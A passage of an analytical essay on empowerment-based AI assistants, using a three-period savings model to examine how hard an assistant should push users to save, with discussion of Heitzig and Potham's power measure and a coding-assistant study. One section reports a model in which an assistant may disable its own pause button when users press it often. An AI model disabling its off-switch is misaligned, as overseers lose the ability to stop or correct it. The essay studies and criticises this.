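This test relies on her present judgment, so it shares a weakness with the long-run criterion. In January she might welcome a change she would reject on payday. The test also doesn't establish whether 10 percent is the right amount. Its advantage is that the assistant has not yet shaped her answer, so someone should ask her about both 10 and 25 percent before the persuasion starts.

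## How strong the pressure should be and when it should stop

Even if everyone agreed that the nurse should save more, an assistant would need to know how hard to push her and when to stop. Both questions have exact answers in a small model with three periods. The model is an illustration, not an estimate, because real people don't know how long they will live or what they will earn and need.

### A three-period illustration

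A woman has wealth of 1 to spend over three periods. Her savings earn no interest, her enjoyment in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, and δ = 1. By the long-run criterion, she should spend a third of her wealth in each period. With β = 0.7, she instead spends 0.417, then 0.343, then 0.240. By the same criterion, this is as bad for her as spending evenly with 2.5 percent less in every period. Losses below use the same measure.

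Now suppose an assistant presses her to save. Because her options in bits grow with the logarithm of her wealth, the pressure can take the form of a bonus, λ times the logarithm of the wealth she carries forward. The weight λ sets how much enjoyment a given gain in options is worth. If she has wealth W and n periods to come after this one, she chooses her spending c to maximize (leaving out constants)

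ln c + βn ln(W − c) + λ ln(W − c)

The best choice is c = W/(1 + βn + λ). With no present bias and no assistant, she would spend W/(1 + n), so the bonus corrects her bias exactly when

λ = (1 − β)n

For her, the right weights are 0.6 in the first period, 0.3 in the second and 0 in the third. With these weights, she spends exactly a third of her money in each period. The weight has to shrink as she ages because she has fewer periods left to provide for, and in the last period she has none.

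If the assistant keeps the weight at 0.6 in all three periods, she spends 0.333, 0.290 and 0.236 of her initial wealth. She leaves 14 percent of it unspent and loses 15 percent, six times the loss from her own bias. If the assistant switches the bonus off in the last period, she spends the remaining 0.377 then and loses only 0.6 percent.

A person with no present bias has nothing to gain. Under a constant weight of 0.6, he spends 0.278 in every period, leaves 17 percent unspent and loses 17 percent. He still loses 2.5 percent if the bonus stops in the last period, because he spends too little in the first two periods and too much in the third. The table compares these schedules with two gentler ones. Its last column gives the share of users who must have β = 0.7 for the assistant to help on average, if the rest have β = 1.

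| Weight in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Loss with β = 0.7 | Loss with β = 1 | Share of biased users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2.5% | 0% | – |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 0.3, 0.15, 0 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 57% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 15% | 17% | Never helps |

Half the ideal pressure gives most of the benefit and causes much less harm. Small departures from the best plan lead to small losses, but the losses rise steeply as the departures grow, so the first part of a correction helps the most.

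This makes it less important to measure each person's bias exactly. Ganong and Noel's data on unemployed households fitted a population in which a quarter had β = 0.5 and the rest had β = 0.9. In the three-period model, such people would lose 2.4 percent on average if left alone. An assistant that assumed the average β of 0.8 for everyone, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, would cut the average loss to 0.8 percent. Nearly all the benefit would go to the more biased quarter, and the others would be about as well off as before.

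Mistakes about when to stop are more expensive. Suppose the assistant starts with the right weight of 0.6 for the woman with β = 0.7. If it stops one period too early, she loses 1 percent. If it correctly lowers the weight to 0.3 in the second period but leaves it there in the third, she loses 8 percent, because she never spends some of her money. (Someone who wants to leave an inheritance would lose less.)

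A longer life widens the gap between the right starting weight and the right final weight. Over 40 years, the same woman would need a weight of 11.7 in the first year, falling by 0.3 each year. If the assistant never lowered the weight, she would spend only 8 percent of her remaining wealth in her last year.

In the three-period model, a constant weight of λ = 5 makes her leave 61 percent of her wealth unspent, and her spending approaches zero as λ grows. An assistant that values only her options acts as if λ were infinite.

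An assistant could try to learn β by comparing her planned and actual spending. She meant to spend 0.333 in the first period and spent 0.417, which in this model implies β = 0.7. But her bank balance would be the same if she had no present bias and got an unexpected bill of 0.084. The assistant would also need to know how long she will live, which she doesn't know herself.

### Matching the person's discount rate

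In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggested matching the assistant's discount rate to the user's, so that the assistant would give up some long-term wealth for the sake of the short term. He warned against taking this far, because his claim that planning for power matches planning for a person's values holds only when the discount factor is close to 1.

The assistant can't infer the rate to match directly from the user's choices. The woman spends 0.417 in the first period, but so would someone with no present bias and a discount factor of about 0.785 per period. An assistant that adopted that figure would treat her present bias as a permanent preference for spending early. It would count enjoyment in the third period as worth 62 percent of enjoyment in the first, although by her own long-run judgment the two are worth the same.

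Suppose instead that the assistant correctly separates β from δ but still discounts as the user does, multiplying everything after the present by β. A weight of 0.3 per remaining period would then become 0.3 × β. A person with β = 0.5 would get a weight of 0.15 but needs 0.5, while a person with no present bias would get the full 0.3 but needs none. Copying each user's present bias therefore gives the least help to the most biased users.

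Changing the discount rate also can't make the assistant approve of a purchase that adds no options. For someone with $1,000, the $100 dinner reduces her options by about 1.5 bits in each of her remaining 40 years, a total of 61 bits. If the assistant discounts each year by a factor of 0.9, the loss falls to about 15 bits, and if it ignores the future, the loss is still 1.5 bits. A lower discount factor weakens the pressure relative to the assistant's other values, but this can lead it to approve of the dinner only if those values include enjoyment.

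### Ending the pressure at a cut-off

Cannell describes empowerment as a guide only to the long-term part of what a person values, beyond some reasonable cut-off. A commenter thought the cut-off would be hard to set. The assistant becomes shortsighted if it is too near and never lets its user spend if it is too far. A fixed number of years creates awkward cases on either side, and the commenter doubted that anyone could easily build a cut-off that adjusts itself.

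The three-period model supports part of each view. A cut-off that switches the bonus off in the last period reduces the biased woman's loss from 15 percent to 0.6 percent, which is most of the reduction any design could achieve. But it works because it is set at a fixed point in her life. A rolling cut-off, such as "more than ten years from now", would move forward as she ages, so when she is 80 the assistant would still favor keeping money for when she is 90.

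A rolling cut-off doesn't exempt near-term pleasures, either. A holiday this summer lowers her bank balance in year eleven as well as this year, so an assistant that looked only at distant years would still object to it. To avoid objecting, the assistant would need a rule about which purchases it shouldn't try to influence.

Death is a natural end date for the pressure to save. Cannell notes that a person's empowerment falls to zero when she dies, so an assistant that measured it properly would place no value on money she still had at death. Since nobody knows the date, the assistant would have to reduce the pressure gradually as her chance of surviving another year fell. This would be right for someone with average prospects, but for a woman of 60 who has just received a terminal diagnosis, it would be right only if she told the assistant about the diagnosis.

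### Learned preferences now, options later

Cannell favored a mixture: the assistant learns what a person enjoys in the short term and uses empowerment as a proxy for everything after that. This works surprisingly well in the three-period model. If the woman has n periods left after this one and will divide her wealth W evenly among them, her later enjoyment is n ln(W/n), which equals n ln W minus a constant. The logarithm of her wealth is therefore an exact substitute for her later enjoyment, as long as the assistant gives it a weight of n.

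An assistant that managed her money by this rule would maximize ln c + n ln(W − c). It would spend exactly a third of her original wealth in each period without knowing what she planned to buy in the second and third. This confirms Cannell's claim in a simple case, but the result depends on the weight n falling from 2 to 1 to 0 and on her enjoyment being logarithmic. With another kind of utility, the logarithm of wealth would no longer be an exact substitute.

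The part that the assistant learns can bring the bias back. Suppose it learns how much she values today's enjoyment by watching her on payday. Since she gives the future a weight of 0.7, it would conclude that enjoyment today is worth 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much as enjoyment later. It would then maximize 1.43 ln c + 2 ln(W − c) in the first period and spend 0.417, the same amount she spends alone. To avoid this, it would have to learn from her choices between one future date and another.

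Cannell expects short-term preferences to be easier to learn than long-term ones. That is plausible for the person's tastes, since a few months of receipts would show whether she prefers concerts to restaurants. It is less plausible for how she weighs a concert this week against having more money later, because she makes that trade-off differently in January than on payday.

The copilot for the simulated lander was also a mixture, and Du and colleagues could find a good weight for it by trying several on simulated pilots. That method doesn't work for retirement saving, because nobody can repeat one person's retirement with different weights to see which suits her.

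The commenter who doubted the cut-off also considered giving an assistant two modes, one for building a person's options and one for working out her goal and helping her reach it. A higher-level program would switch modes when it detected that she meant to commit herself. The commenter expected this to cause other problems. One such problem for a saver is that a long-planned trip and an impulse buy both look like commitments when she pays.

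### Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by taking her discounted chance of attaining each goal she might have, squaring these chances, adding them up and converting the total to bits. A goal can be any set of states of the world. A goal she has already attained counts as 1, and each period she has to wait for a goal multiplies its value by a discount factor γ_h, which is below 1.

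Two further settings determine how the assistant treats her power over time. The discount factor γ_r sets how much it cares about her later power compared with her power now. The parameter η makes it dislike an uneven path. For a single person, and with the paper's other settings at their simplest values, the assistant tries to keep this total small:

Σ γ_rᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ)

Here Pₜ is her power at date t. With η = 1 and γ_r close to 1, 4 bits at each of three dates gives a total of 0.19, while 2, 4 and 6 bits gives 0.33, although the average is 4 bits in both cases.

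Economists recommend an even path for spending, but here the preference for an even path applies to what a person could still do. Someone who spends her savings evenly over retirement has steadily less power. If it falls from 6 bits to 4 and then to 2, the last date accounts for about three-quarters of the total that the assistant tries to reduce. So η makes the assistant focus mostly on the end of her life, when the pressure should disappear according to the three-period model. A low γ_r has the opposite effect.

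An appendix to the paper describes a version that suits this purpose better. It first combines each person's power over her own lifetime, using a discount factor specific to her that could reflect her life expectancy. An assistant built this way would press a 90-year-old less than a 40-year-old. Heitzig and Potham chose not to use this approach in their main version, partly because they wanted a measure of humanity's power at each moment.

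### Whether enjoyment now counts

Enjoyment counts in this measure if it is the attainment of a goal, such as eating a good dinner. The attained goal scores 1, however much pleasure it brings. But spending the money puts other goals out of reach. Suppose a woman has $100 and could use it next year for any one of four things, including a dinner. If γ_h = 0.95 for a year, each goal contributes 0.95², or 0.90, and together they give her 1.85 bits. If she has the dinner now, that goal contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing, so she has 0 bits, which is less than if she keeps the money.

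Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could start out not knowing a person's goals, form beliefs about them as it watches her, and weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. How quickly it learned and forgot would determine where it fell between an assistant that only empowers her and one that only serves her current goals.

In the example, let p be the probability that she wants the dinner. Having it now scores p, while waiting a year scores 0.90 whichever goal she has, so the assistant favors having the dinner now if it is more than 90 percent sure she wants it. But if it can reconsider every day, waiting one more day lowers the score by only about 0.03 percent at the same yearly discount factor. The assistant would then have to be about 99.97 percent sure before it preferred the dinner today to the dinner tomorrow. It would face the same comparison the next day, as with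 the ever-improving wine.

The answer changes if her goal has a date. If she wants dinner on her anniversary, waiting a day makes that goal unattainable, so the assistant favors going tonight once it thinks she more likely than not wants this. Whether the assistant favors enjoyment over waiting therefore depends heavily on how the designers describe goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related weakness, that a list of goals can distort the measure when it includes many more variations of some goals than of others.

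The effect of weighting goals by likelihood also depends, as before, on where the assistant gets its beliefs about her goals. If it learns them from her payday purchases, it will become sure that she wants whatever she buys on impulse.

### Why their assistant delays but eventually obeys

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. They analyze a person who wants one of two things, A or B, and gives the wrong answer by accident with probability ε each time she is asked. The assistant commits itself in advance to act after she has given the same order k times in a row. If her answers conflict, the process starts again. Her ability to get what she wants is then

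γ_hᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γ_hᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

More confirmations prevent mistakes but take time, and γ_h determines how much the delay reduces the person's ability. With γ_h = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, her ability is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once and then acts. It would obey at once with γ_h = 0.9 and ask three times with γ_h = 0.9999.

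The assistant eventually obeys because an order it never carried out would give her no power. If she could never get A or B, neither would count as attainable. This measure therefore has an advantage over counting affordable bundles, where money adds to her options even if she never gets to spend it.

However, this result depends heavily on the advance commitment. Just before the assistant acts, she can still get either A or B, which is worth about 0.9 bits to her. Once it has acted, she has one of them and no choice left, which is worth 0 bits. If the assistant were free to reconsider just before acting, and she could still expect it to obey later, asking again would score higher on its measure. The formal result also assumes γ_r = 0, so the assistant cares only about her present power. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human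 Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) say that the assistant asks more often as either γ_h or γ_r rises.

Asking for confirmation helps catch slips, such as ordering two sofas instead of one, but it doesn't address present bias. A woman who is about to spend the $100 she had planned to save means to spend it, and she will confirm the purchase as often as the assistant asks that afternoon. If the assistant had asked her a month earlier, she would have said she wanted to save the money.

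The assistant's willingness to be switched off has limits too. Heitzig and Potham model an assistant that can disable its own pause button. It generally leaves the button working because being able to pause it gives the person an extra option, but she loses its help while it is paused. In one simulation, she has 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, and γ_r = 0.99. Unless she is very unlikely to destroy the assistant, it keeps the pause button working only if it expects her to press it on fewer than about one in eleven occasions.

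By that reasoning, someone who got tired of prompts to save and often paused them would be the most likely to lose the pause button. A bank or regulator that wanted users to be able to stop the prompts would have to keep the button out of the assistant's control.

### Completing the obvious and stopping there

A newer method for language models almost entirely avoids the pressure to accumulate. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained models to suggest code while a programmer types. They observed that a programmer typing something predictable has little influence over what comes next, so an assistant can empower her by writing the predictable part and stopping where she has a real decision to make.

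The training examples came from programs written by a language model standing in for human programmers. Each program was cut off at a random point. A different language model then estimated how likely each possible continuation was, and the assistant was trained to suggest only the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. If someone were filling in a pension form, an assistant trained this way would enter her name and employer and stop at the contribution rate.

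Eighteen people tried the method in a double-blind study. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| | With the new training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
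| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

If people had no real preference, a result at least this favorable to the new assistant would occur about 1.5 percent of the time. Eleven of the 18 also found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves decisions to them, but it covered two competitive programming problems and no decisions about money.

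The method creates no pressure to save because it counts only how much the person's next action affects what follows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also counts the person's influence at later dates, discounted by a factor γ. Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0, so their assistant gains nothing when a person holds on to money to have more choices next year. The earlier paper's theorem also doesn't cover their assistant, because it links empowerment to reward only when γ is large enough.

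It also would not address present bias. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could carry out actions a person would predictably take. If the woman in the three-period model always spends 0.417 in the first period, such an assistant might learn to spend it for her. It could just as easily learn to turn down invitations for someone who always works and regrets it. It would make both habits easier to keep, whether or not they are good for the person.

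### Limits that people set for themselves

A bonus on saving, whatever its weight, still rewards people for saving more after they have saved enough, which a minimum balance does not do. Suppose the woman must carry at least 0.667 out of the first period and at least 0.333 out of the second. With β = 0.7 she would like to carry less, so she keeps exactly the minimum and spends exactly a third of her money in each period. Someone with no present bias would have kept those amounts anyway, so the minimum doesn't affect him. Neither of them loses anything.

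Someone still has to choose the minimum, and it could be wrong for a person who has a good reason to spend early. The woman herself is the obvious person to choose it, before the first period begins. All three periods are still in the future at that point, so β reduces the value of each equally and she would choose the two minimums above. She needs to know how much she wants to keep, but neither she nor the assistant needs to know her β. The clients in Anett John's savings trial had a harder task, because they had to guess how large a penalty would stop them.

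If she can cancel the minimum whenever she likes, it gives her little protection, because she will cancel it in the first period, spend 0.417 and lose the same 2.5 percent as before. If she can never cancel it, she is still bound by it when her mother falls ill. A notice period gives her some protection and some flexibility. Suppose a cancellation takes effect one period after she asks for it. In the first period she would like to spend more immediately, but canceling would only let her spend more in the second period at the expense of the third, and at that point she values spending in those two periods equally. She therefore leaves the minimum alone unless her circumstances have changed.

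A period here lasts only as long as an enjoyment feels immediate. Since a delay of a few hours substantially weakened present bias in some experiments on work, requiring a day's or a week's notice might be enough for ordinary purchases. She could not wait that long in some emergencies, so she would want to keep some money outside the arrangement.

An assistant could help run this kind of commitment by showing her how often she had missed her own target, suggesting a minimum, moving the money, and asking each January whether the amount still suited her. It would leave her alone between these January reviews because it would have no score that rose with her balance. It would help her less if she were naive, since she would see no reason to restrict herself. Most people offered a locked account in the trial by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin didn't open one, so many might decline a minimum too.

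The assistant's own promises also matter, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would often choose to bind itself for this reason. In one of their examples, it offers labeled buttons, and pressing one commits it to the behavior on the label. One button could read "hold me to my minimum" and another "book it and don't ask again". An assistant that maximized the original measure of empowerment would have no reason to make such promises, since that measure doesn't depend on what people believe.

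People can use the same arrangement to enjoy themselves more. The nurse's anxious colleague, who saves 15 percent of his pay instead of the 10 percent he plans, could have the extra 5 percent go into a holiday account each month and tell the assistant to book a holiday every June. He would need the notice period as much as she does, because he will probably want to cancel in May.
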